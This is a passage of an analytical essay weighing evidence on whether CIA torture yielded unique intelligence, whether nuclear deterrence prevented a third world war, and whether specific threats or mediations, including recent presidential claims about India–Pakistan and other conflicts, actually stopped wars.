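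Six Republican members of the committee, led by Saxby Chambliss, also defended the programme's results in a dissent. They objected that the staff had not interviewed anyone from the CIA. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult while the staff were working, so the committee used transcripts of interviews by the CIA's inspector general instead. The lack of interviews is a weakness, because an analyst can explain why a report that looks trivial in the file seemed important at the time, but it doesn't affect facts such as the date of Padilla's arrest.

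Part of the disagreement was about when the torture began. The dissenters pointed out that interrogators had kept Abu Zubaydah awake for most of several days in April 2002, before he described Padilla. The committee treated August as the start because that was when the CIA began using the techniques the Justice Department had approved. If the sleep deprivation in April counts as torture, coercion could have contributed to what he said about Padilla. That still wouldn't support the CIA's claim about its approved programme, and there was also the information from Pakistan.

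The two sides also disagreed about what it means to have information already. Long before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, CIA files contained reports about the courier who led the agency to him. The committee took these reports as evidence that torture was unnecessary, and found that the most accurate information from a prisoner about the courier had come before interrogators used the techniques on him. The CIA replied that a name in a file of thousands is of little use until somebody realises that it matters, and that later interrogations had helped its analysts to do so. It also pointed out that some prisoners had told obvious lies about the courier under torture, which suggested that they were protecting him. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the technique very hard to fault, because the agency can count both true and false answers as successes.

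The committee was testing the value of torturing prisoners, but the CIA and the dissenters often defended the value of questioning them at all. Captured terrorists do know useful things, and some told the CIA a good deal. Reviewers will therefore find far more contributions if they credit the programme with everything prisoners said than if they count only what torture added.

At a press conference on December 11, 2014, CIA Director John Brennan said that prisoners who had undergone the techniques later provided useful information, but that whether the techniques caused them to do so was "unknowable". He is right that nobody can rerun an interrogation without the waterboard. Comparing the 39 prisoners who underwent the techniques with the others would not help much, since the CIA chose the 39 partly because it thought they knew more. An experiment could settle the matter, but no decent government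 would run it, and torture would be illegal whatever the result.

Still, much of what the CIA had claimed could be checked, because it concerned dates. Interrogators who start in August cannot have caused an arrest in May. Where the order of events does fit, the files don't show whether the prisoner would have talked anyway, so Brennan's word "unknowable" is fair. But the CIA had not told the Justice Department this. Its own inspector general had warned in 2004 that the effectiveness of its techniques was hard to measure, and had found no evidence that the plots the CIA was said to have stopped were imminent. The following year government lawyers renewed their approval, relying on the agency's assurance that the techniques had produced intelligence it could not have got without them.

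## Did nuclear weapons prevent a third world war?

Nuclear weapons probably made a third world war less likely, but nobody has shown that one would have broken out without them. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent more than four decades as heavily armed rivals without going to war with each other.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the Cold War the "long peace" in a 1986 article. International Policy Digest quotes his judgement that it had produced the longest stability among great powers that the century had known. He knew how many people had died in other wars since 1945, and an essay in E-International Relations points out that he meant a stable system of great powers rather than an absence of violence. Gaddis gave nuclear weapons much of the credit, but he also credited the world's division between two dominant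 powers and the satellites that let each side watch the other.

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, put the chance of a major war between nuclear-armed states close to zero. He thought more countries could safely acquire the weapons if they did so gradually.

The claim that great powers have not fought each other since 1945 is slightly too simple. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. If China was a great power by then, the long peace began in 1953. Soviet and Chinese soldiers also fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, though the clashes stayed small.

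### How the threat should work

Gaddis and Waltz mainly described general deterrence, a standing threat of retaliation that keeps an adversary from considering an attack at all. Before 1945 an attacker could hope to escape retaliation by winning quickly. Nuclear weapons removed that hope, because a country whose army has lost can still destroy the victor's cities if enough of its weapons survive the first strike. Leaders can also foresee this destruction, which Joseph Nye and colleagues at Harvard called the "crystal ball effect" in 1983. They suggested that the emperors who went to war in 1914 would have drawn back if they could have seen 1918.

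Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, its leaders might have doubted that any American president would carry out the threat, because using nuclear weapons to defend Hamburg would have meant risking Chicago.

The economist Thomas Schelling answered that a conventional war could turn nuclear without the president deliberately making that choice. A war in Germany would have been fought among thousands of nuclear weapons, with frightened commanders and broken communications, and neither government could have been sure of stopping it in time. If an attacker values a conquest as a gain of 1 and a nuclear war as a loss of 100, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 1%, and no general could guarantee that the risk was that low.

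The protection against ordinary war therefore depends on some real risk of nuclear war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models this trade-off. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Conversely, two rivals who are confident that no fight between them will turn nuclear can risk more conventional fights, which is known as the stability-instability paradox.

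### Reasons for peace without the bomb

John Mueller, who later questioned how dangerous most foiled terrorist plots were, made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence in 1988. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that anyone who credits the bomb with preventing a war has to assume one would otherwise have happened. He thinks it probably wouldn't have.

World war was already appalling by 1945. The Second World War had just killed some 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. Memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second because, Mueller argues, Germany and Japan still wanted territory enough to fight for it, even though most countries had learned the lesson. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union were able to start a world war, and each was comfortably dominant in its own sphere. Soviet doctrine also favoured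 revolution and subversion over open conquest.

Mueller's best evidence is American industrial capacity. During the Second World War the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots, while also fighting Germany and Japan. Stalin knew from this that even if the Red Army overran Western Europe, it could not stop the Americans from mobilising behind an ocean and coming back, as they had after 1941.

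I would expect this to deter a careful leader, but Mueller's own comparison shows the trouble with relying on it.

 

Mueller likens the Soviets after a successful invasion to the Japanese after Pearl Harbor: they would have gained a lot but had no way to stop an American recovery. But Japan attacked anyway, hoping that the Americans would lose heart. Mueller also says that the people who started both world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. The fear of a long conventional war doesn't deter anyone who expects a short one, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow even a short war. This is the strongest reason to think that nuclear weapons added something to the deterrents Mueller lists.

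How much nuclear weapons helped prevent a third world war depends on whether Soviet leaders were ever tempted to start one. Winston Churchill said in 1950 that only the American bomb protected Europe from an overwhelming attack. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, never believed that Soviet leaders thought it was in their interests to invade Western Europe, with or without a nuclear deterrent.

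Historians have read many of the Warsaw Pact's military plans. A Czechoslovak plan of 1964 had troops reaching Lyon in about nine days, and a Polish exercise of 1979 had troops reaching the Rhine in seven. Both assumed that NATO had attacked first. In 2001 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that researchers had not yet found serious plans for unprovoked aggression against Western Europe in the Soviet archives. The historian Vojtech Mastny, who led a project to collect Warsaw Pact documents, concluded that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant to a war that the other side did not want to start.

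These findings support Mueller, but every one of the plans dates from after Hiroshima. If deterrence had worked perfectly, Soviet planners would never have considered an unprovoked invasion, so the archives would contain no plans for one in that case either. Stalin was also willing to back a war when the risk looked low. He approved North Korea's invasion in 1950 after deciding that the Americans would probably stay out. His decision doesn't settle whether American nuclear weapons or American industrial capacity made the risk in Europe look high.

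Conventional armies may also have kept the peace. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* notes that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault. Governments that trusted nuclear weapons to prevent such an assault would have had less reason to spend so much.

Trade is a weaker explanation, since the superpowers traded little with each other. Gaddis even thought that their economic independence helped to prevent war between them. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, which re-examined an earlier study of trade and military disputes, found no effect of trade on war between states. Common institutions are a more plausible explanation for peace in Western Europe, where France and Germany stopped preparing to fight each other. But the Soviet Union did not belong to those institutions, and NATO, the main military one,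 relied on American nuclear weapons.

Before he wrote about the spread of nuclear weapons, Waltz argued that two dominant powers are safer than several, because each can concentrate on the other and neither depends much on its allies. That arrangement ended in 1991. Most people who remember the Second World War have died, and Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, is not content with its borders. Yet the great powers have still not fought each other directly, so it is hard to argue that a two-power world, memory of the war or contentment was necessary for peace among them, at least in recent decades.

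Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so nobody has seen what happens when they are withdrawn. The war in Ukraine counts against Mueller's view that major war among developed countries was becoming obsolete. NATO's refusal to send troops fits nuclear deterrence well, but Russia's arsenal may also have made the invasion easier to attempt, which would complicate the case that nuclear weapons prevent war.

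### Luck in a crisis

The peace may also have survived by luck. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have disputed Orlov's account. But the brigade had sent four submarines, so Arkhipov was on B-59 partly by chance.

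On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm an attack, so his decision may not have been necessary to prevent a war, though it removed one way a war could have started.

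Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found many less famous incidents for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence because he took it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm then set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan argues that safeguards can interact in ways their designers never imagined, and that military organisations have reasons to hide such failures instead of learning from them.

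Other scholars read the same history as a success for deterrence. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist who reviewed the known close calls in 2017, credited prudence and effective controls more than luck. On this view, Arkhipov and Petrov were careful because they knew what a nuclear war would do. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* argues more modestly that nuclear weapons made statecraft considerably more cautious, and that the record undermines the claim that disaster is the only alternative to disarmament. It also cautions that the same safeguards and common sense may not last another seventy years.

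Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear policy, objects to treating every crisis that ended without nuclear war as proof that leaders had it under control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that scholars and officials often admit that luck played a role in a crisis but still draw lessons as if leaders had managed it, which makes them overconfident about the next one.

Counting crises or near misses can't settle the argument. Sagan and Pelopidas take a better approach, asking what stopped each incident from escalating and whether anyone had planned for that to happen. Tertrais can fairly cite a radar check that worked as designed as support for his view, but he can hardly cite the choice of which submarine Arkhipov boarded.

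Even a near miss that ended safely only because people were cautious is poor evidence that nuclear weapons prevented a world war. Fear of the weapons made Petrov careful, but without them there would have been no missile warning for him to judge. These incidents mainly help to estimate the danger of relying on deterrence, which is a separate question from whether deterrence also prevented deliberate wars.

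### Is the peace long enough to rule out chance?

It may also be that nothing prevented a third world war and the world has merely had a long gap between very large wars. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested this idea in 2018 and restated the test in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019). The test covers the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a standard data set. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

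| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (also counted above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing had changed in 1945. He kept the date of every war but drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95. In 62% of these histories, at least one period as long as the one after 1939 had as few large wars. Long calm periods are normal because war sizes vary so much. The Second World War killed more than 16 million people in battle, while the median war killed about 8,000. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

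The 62% includes calm periods that begin at any time in the 181 years. That is appropriate for somebody who notices a calm period and wonders whether it means anything. But defenders of nuclear deterrence start from 1945 because the bomb first appeared then, not because they were looking for a calm period.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, count 38 wars between states since 1946 in the same data. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, we would expect nine or ten large wars, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 6%. By this rough calculation, the calm after 1945 is more surprising than the 62% suggests, but chance could still explain it.

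Neither percentage isolates the effect of nuclear weapons. Most of the 38 wars involved no nuclear-armed state, so a real decline in large wars could have been unrelated to the bomb. Clauset also accepts that his test can rule out only a dramatic change after 1945.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, look much further back, at 565 conflicts since the first century AD that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed more than 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is slightly more than half, so Cirillo and Taleb find no evidence for or against a real change. When they scale past deaths up to match today's population, the average gap shrinks to 35 years, and the chance of sixty years without such a conflict falls to about 18%.

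The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined. Much of the dispute over this claim comes from how war deaths are measured. Pinker often divides war deaths by population, which makes sense for estimating one person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that this nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are as large and frequent as ever.

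Pinker has support from statisticians who look for the date when the pattern changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, model the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest, and find 1950 the most likely turning point. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also arrives at 1950, but finds 1939 and 1965 likely too. A change in 1939 would have come before the bomb, while one in 1965 would fit the period when both superpowers could destroy each other. With a range that wide, the date can't show whether nuclear weapons or the memory of the war caused the change.

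*Pi-Change* (2026) also finds support for a long peace, using data that include civil wars. But its method assumes that 1914 and 1939 are likely turning points, so it provides little independent evidence about the date.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). The Mershon Center at Ohio State University, where he taught, reports his finding that any decline in the deadliness of war is within the normal range of variation. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes him as saying that the median rate at which states start conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then dropped by more than half. That timing fits poorly with the nuclear explanation, because the rate fell as the superpowers were cutting their arsenals.

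Braumoeller also counted wars that involved the whole system of great powers, which is closer to what people mean by a world war. There were about two per century over five centuries, or a 2% chance each year. By the quiet-years formula, 81 years without one would happen about 20% of the time even if nothing had changed. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favour of the hypothesis that something made such wars impossible after 1945.

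That would turn even odds into a probability of about 83%, which is respectable evidence that something changed. But it supports every explanation that predicts peace, not just nuclear deterrence. If the superpowers were content with the status quo, as Mueller argues, we would expect the same 81 years without a world war.

### Pairs of states with the bomb

Because world wars are rare, researchers can instead compare pairs of states, called dyads. If nuclear weapons prevent war, two countries that both have them should fight each other less than similar pairs that don't. Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) seemed to confirm this. It found that the odds of war dropped sharply when both states had nuclear weapons, though disputes and war became more likely when only one did.

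The estimated effect was implausibly large. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) note that it implied pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* (2013), they had blamed a computational error. If a group has no wars, an ordinary regression has no finite best estimate of how much safer it is, and the software may return a meaningless, enormous number. The same problem occurs in medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. With more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war between nuclear-armed pairs and others.

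There is too little data for a statistically insignificant result to show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with a total of 1,115 years of observation. If comparable pairs without the bomb went to war once per 5,000 years of observation, the nuclear pairs would have had an 80% chance of avoiding war even if their weapons did nothing.

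It is also unclear which pairs of countries are comparable. Most of the 13,813 pairs without nuclear weapons resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight. The nuclear pairs include allies such as Britain and France and bitter rivals such as India and Pakistan. On Bailo and Goldsmith's conflict scale, nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and pairs without the weapons averaged 0.01. Countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to build a bomb, so this difference is not evidence that nuclear weapons multiplied conflict by 25.

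Bailo and Goldsmith therefore tried to construct a counterfactual for three pairs of states: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they used a weighted average of other pairs to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons, and compared it with the conflict after the real pair went nuclear. The stability-instability paradox, which they were testing, predicts more conventional conflict than in the counterfactual, and only one of the three cases fitted it. This is a better comparison than one with Tanzania and Turkey, but it still depends on whether an average of other countries' conflicts can represent a dispute like the one over Kashmir.

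There are more crises and smaller conflicts to study than world wars. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. States facing a nuclear-armed opponent were more restrained in using violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. The superpowers did this when they armed opposite sides in Afghanistan. Nuclear weapons may have moved some of the fighting to other countries, and a count of wars between the two rivals would not include that fighting.

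India and Pakistan provide the most direct test, because they have fought repeatedly since both acquired the bomb. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war, so it contradicts the claim that nuclear states never fight wars. But India did not send troops across the line dividing Kashmir.

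Šumit Ganguly argues in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping the Kargil crisis and another in 2001–02 from becoming full-scale wars. India's army chief during Kargil, quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith, said instead that India's leaders held back because they wanted international support. Ganguly doubts that world opinion could have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election. Both motives could have played a part, and Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to settle the matter with the available evidence.

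The fighting in May 2025 went further in some respects. After gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir, India struck targets deep inside Pakistan, and each side attacked the other's air bases with missiles or drones. They agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Believers in deterrence can point out that neither army attempted a large invasion. Sceptics can reply that nuclear weapons did not stop the two countries from attacking each other's bases, and that four days of fighting provide little evidence about what would have happened if it had continued.

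In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) expects nuclear weapons to keep India and Pakistan from an all-out war over territory, but not to prevent terrorist attacks, retaliation or further escalation. He also considers deterrence between the two countries unstable, partly because they don't use their established channels for talking in a crisis.

A limited war is itself dangerous because it may escalate. Clauset and colleagues studied how annual battle deaths changed within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but wars between states showed no such tendency. The data included only 18 conflicts between states that lasted more than a year, so the evidence is thin, and it comes mostly from countries without nuclear weapons.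 Still, it gives little reason to assume that a war between nuclear powers would stay small because it started small.

### Whether the protection was worth the risk

Even if nuclear weapons prevented a world war, they may not have been worth the risk. Suppose that without them there would be a 2% chance each year of a conventional world war that kills 50 million people, and that they cut this to 0.5%. They would then save an average of 750,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, the weapons reduce expected deaths only if the annual chance of nuclear war is below 0.15%.

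All of these numbers are invented except the 2%, which is Braumoeller's average, and the 50 million, which is Mueller's figure for the Second World War. The assumption that deterrence prevents three-quarters of world wars is generous. Even so, the conclusion depends on whether the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to 0.1% or to Hellman's estimate of 1%, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to show which.

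## Can a single crisis show that a threat or a mediator stopped a war?

A single crisis can do so if surviving records show that somebody planned an attack and then dropped it because of the threat or the mediation. Such records are rare. Most claims to have stopped a war rest only on the fact that there was tension, somebody intervened, and no war followed.

In 1977 the political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished general deterrence from immediate deterrence. General deterrence is a standing threat, the kind Gaddis and Waltz had in mind, such as the troops NATO keeps in Estonia. Immediate deterrence is a threat made in a crisis to stop an attack that an adversary is actively considering. An example would be the American president telephoning Moscow with a warning after Russian tanks gathered at the Estonian border.

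Failure is much easier to observe than success, because an attack has a date and leaves behind orders and casualties. When general deterrence succeeds, there is no crisis, so historians have no event to study. When immediate deterrence succeeds, there is a crisis, but the success is a decision not to attack, which a leader may never have written down.

### Two readings of the same crises

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, studied 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect it. They included a crisis if the attacker made an open threat and the defender answered with one, in words or by moving troops. They counted deterrence as a success if the attacker won no major concessions under threat and used at most minor force, with a threshold of 200 to 250 deaths. Israel's threats against Syria in 1970 counted as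 a success even though Syrian tanks entered Jordan, because the deaths stayed below the threshold.

Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had the stronger forces nearby and close economic and political ties to the threatened state. Nuclear weapons and formal alliances made no systematic difference.

Morgan had also required that the attacker hold back mainly because of the deterrent threat. Huth and Russett wrote that this judgement "cannot be made definitively", although they were satisfied that the deterrent threat was largely responsible in each of their successes. Their evidence is better than the elephant powder, since somebody had at least threatened to attack. But their rules establish only that the attacker held back after the deterrent threat, and readers have to trust their judgement that the threat was the cause.

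Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, went through the cases again using the same definition of deterrence but asking for much more evidence. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, compares the results, using a revised list of 58 crises that Huth and Russett had published by then:

| | Huth and Russett | Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that an attack was possible | Threats or troop movements | Documents and historical accounts that show a serious intention |
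| Evidence that the defender would resist | Threats or troop movements | A credible intention to fight |
| Crises accepted | 58 | 10 |
| Successes | 34 | 2 at most |

Fearon notes that there was only one robust success in about ninety years by Lebow and Stein's standard. That was in 1964, when President Johnson warned Turkey not to invade Cyprus and it didn't. Huth and Russett excluded even that case because the United States had not threatened to fight.

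One disputed crisis came just after the Second World War, when the Soviet Union demanded bases on the Turkish straits and the United States backed Turkey. Huth and Russett counted this as a success for deterrence. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that the Soviets were planning an attack, and cited historians who describe the Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic and show that Turkey understood it that way. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett replied that British intelligence had reported Soviet troop movements in March 1946. They argued that these movements, together with the verbal threats, were consistent with a possible intention to use force.

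The troop movements are also consistent with a bluff. They gave Turkey reason to be frightened, but they don't show that Stalin would have attacked if the Americans had stayed out. However, the Soviet archives were still largely closed in 1990, so the lack of a known plan was not strong evidence that none had existed.

Huth and Russett also objected more broadly that Lebow and Stein had not set out rules that another researcher could apply without knowing how each crisis ended, and that the necessary documents are not available for some crises. This is a fair criticism, because a historian who knows that no attack came may find it easy to conclude that nobody meant to attack. But Huth and Russett accepted that intentions matter. They had removed some cases from their own first list after new evidence suggested that the supposed attacker never intended to attack.

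Studies can disagree about whether deterrence succeeded in the same crisis. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, and the United States sent warships. Achen and Snidal (1989) point out in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* that one study coded the crisis as a success for deterrence, another coded it as a failure, and a third left it out as not acute enough. Whether deterrence succeeded depends partly on whether the Americans were trying to prevent shelling or an invasion.

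### Why strong threats can look weak

Lebow and Stein concluded that threats made in a crisis hardly ever work, and blamed psychological biases that lead determined leaders to ignore warnings. Fearon argues that the same low success rate would also occur if leaders behaved rationally, because governments choose which crises to start. Since backing down from a public threat makes a leader look weak at home, a leader who expects the other side to resist will usually start a crisis only if he wants something badly enough to risk a war. The defender's warning then rarely changes his mind, because he allowed for it before he started the crisis.

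Suppose 100 governments consider threatening a country whose ally they expect to stay out, and another 100 consider threatening a country whose ally they expect to fight. Whenever a crisis starts, the ally issues a warning. In each group, 80 governments are opportunists that want concessions but will back down if warned. The other 20 are determined, and 80% of those that start a crisis will attack despite the warning.

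| | Ally expected to stay out | Ally expected to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 80 | 2 |
| Determined governments that start a crisis | 20 | 10 |
| Total crises | 100 | 12 |
| Attacks | 16 | 8 |
| Crises that end without an attack | 84% | 33% |

The ally's firm reputation halved the number of attacks by keeping 88 governments from starting a crisis. A researcher who saw only the crises would have no data on those governments, and might conclude that an ally with a firm reputation is worse at preventing attacks.

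If another researcher discards all the opportunists because they never seriously intended to attack, 30 crises remain, and 24 of them end in an attack. Warnings then seem to work only one time in five, the same rate as Lebow and Stein's two in ten. The example's numbers are invented, so the match is not evidence about history. But the example shows that threats can prevent many attacks even when their success rate against determined challengers is low.

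Fearon compares two German decisions. In 1902 German diplomats had reason to think the United States would not resist if Germany used force to collect debts from Venezuela. President Theodore Roosevelt then massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor seems to have thought Russia at least as likely as not to fight if Austria attacked Serbia, but he backed Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation did not stop him, even though it was a far more believable threat than Roosevelt's.

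This argument could be misused to excuse any failed threat, by saying that the threat must have worked on everybody else, so it needs a prediction that could turn out false. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) tested one on Huth and Russett's 58 crises. It predicted that warnings in a crisis should be more likely to fail when the challenger already had reason to expect the defender to fight. Alliances and geographical closeness fitted this prediction, but trade did not. Defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely to fight, yet their warnings were also more likely to succeed. The argument is sound in principle, but the evidence for how much it explains is mixed.

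Achen and Snidal make a related criticism of studies that test deterrence by examining crises in detail. A crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed, so a collection of crises leaves out the cases where it worked. They value case studies as a source of explanations but consider them too biased to test whether deterrence works.

Some researchers prefer studies that include pairs of states that never had a crisis, but these studies tend to understate the effect on pairs that had a reason to fight. Suppose such a study finds that an alliance lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points, but half the pairs never had any reason to fight. All of the effect then comes from the other half, where the alliance lowers the chance of war by twenty points.

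These criticisms concern how often threats work. A historian can still show that a particular threat worked if the records are good enough.

### Wars that presidents say they stopped

Harry Truman claimed after leaving office that he had made Stalin withdraw from Iran in 1946 by sending him an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that it had been his "great honor to settle eight wars", according to Israel National News' *Trump at UN General Assembly* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что урегулировал пять войн благодаря угрозе введения пошлин* (2026) reports that in December he said the threat of tariffs alone had settled five conflicts. An economic threat can deter an attack in the same way as a military one, because deterrence depends on the harm the attacker expects. But CNN's reporters, in CP24's *Fact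 check* (2026), call the list of eight highly flawed and point out that two of them were never wars while Trump was in office.

Egypt and Ethiopia were not at war. Their dispute concerns a dam Ethiopia built on the Blue Nile, which Egypt fears will reduce its water supply. Egyptian leaders have made threats about the dam for years, but there is no public evidence that Egypt was preparing an attack in 2025. Trump didn't settle the dispute. Ethiopia opened the dam that September without an agreement, and in January 2026 he offered to restart mediation. Egypt's president welcomed the offer, which suggests he saw some value in American involvement. Still, Egypt had other reasons not to attack, since Sudan lies between the two countries and destroying a full dam would flood it.

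The claim about Serbia and Kosovo has a little more support. Trump said in June 2025 that the two had been about to fight a big war and that he had threatened to stop trading with them. Kosovo's president, Vjosa Osmani, credited him with preventing an escalation but published no evidence. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, denied that Serbia had planned any escalation. Each had an obvious motive to say this even if it was untrue, because Kosovo depends on American protection and governments don't like to admit that they were about to invade a neighbour. NATO has had troops in Kosovo since 1999, so Serbia had good reason not to attack even without a trade threat.

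The evidence of a danger is better for September 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Serbia massed troops, tanks and artillery near Kosovo after a deadly gun battle there. American officials publicly told it to pull back, and within days it withdrew many of these forces. Serbia denied that it had intended to invade, so this case has the same weakness as Turkey in 1946, but outsiders could at least see the buildup and the partial withdrawal.

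### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan were already fighting in May 2025, and the United States probably helped to end it. Vice President JD Vance telephoned India's prime minister on May 9, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief and to both foreign ministers. On May 10 President Trump announced a ceasefire before either government did. India does not deny the calls, but says that the two armies used their own hotline to agree to a ceasefire after Pakistan asked for one.

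Trump repeated in October 2026 that his tariff threats had halted the fighting between India and Pakistan, an account New Delhi rejects, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Claims Credit on India-Pakistan, Netanyahu as Iran Dispute Deepens* (2026). His commerce secretary had told a federal court in May 2025 that the ceasefire came about only after Trump offered both countries access to American trade. This clearly implies that the offer was necessary, but the government was defending the president's power to impose tariffs when it made the claim. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil, and the ceasefire survived. The threat may still have mattered on May 10, but continued access to trade on good terms was evidently not necessary to keep the peace.

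The two governments' statements don't help much. India has insisted for decades that no outsider may mediate its disputes with Pakistan, so it would probably deny American influence even if that influence had been large. Pakistan wants outsiders to take an interest in Kashmir and has worked hard to please Trump, so it would have had reason to praise him even if he had contributed little. It nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize in June 2025, and its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, has said in public that without him the war might have left nobody alive to tell the story.

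Trump makes the larger claim that he prevented a nuclear war. In July 2026 he told reporters that the war "was going to go nuclear", according to ANI's *Trump: I Stopped India-Pakistan Nuclear War* (2026). He said that Sharif had credited him with saving 30 to 50 million lives, and that India and Pakistan had been fighting for a week and had lost eleven planes. But the fighting lasted four days, and a year earlier he had said five planes.

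There was some reason for alarm. Early on May 10, India struck an air base close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced that Sharif had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister then said none had been scheduled. India's foreign secretary later told members of parliament that Pakistan had given no nuclear signals. Nobody has published evidence that either side prepared a nuclear weapon for use.

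Suppose that the fighting had a 2% chance of becoming nuclear if it continued, and that American pressure raised the chance of a ceasefire that day from 50% to 80%. The Americans would have reduced the risk of nuclear war by 0.6 percentage points. With tens of millions of lives at stake, that would be a great achievement, but even without them there would have been about a 99% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Trump's supporters can reasonably admire the diplomacy without accepting his account of what it prevented.

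### Whether the peace lasts

The best evidence that a tariff threat stopped a war comes from Thailand and Cambodia, which fought along their border in July 2025. Thailand at first rejected outside mediation. Trump then telephoned both leaders and said he would make no trade deals while they were fighting. Two days later they agreed to a ceasefire at talks hosted by Malaysia, and both thanked him. Malaysia's prime minister was already urging them to stop, so the threat may not have been necessary, but Thailand's change of position is some evidence that it contributed.

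Heavy fighting broke out again that December and continued until a second ceasefire stopped it. Another conflict on the list, the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, resumed in a larger form with new American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which PBS News' *A timeline of Trump's shifting statements* (2026) dates to February 28, 2026. A ceasefire that lasts a few months can still save many lives, but it's misleading to call the war settled.

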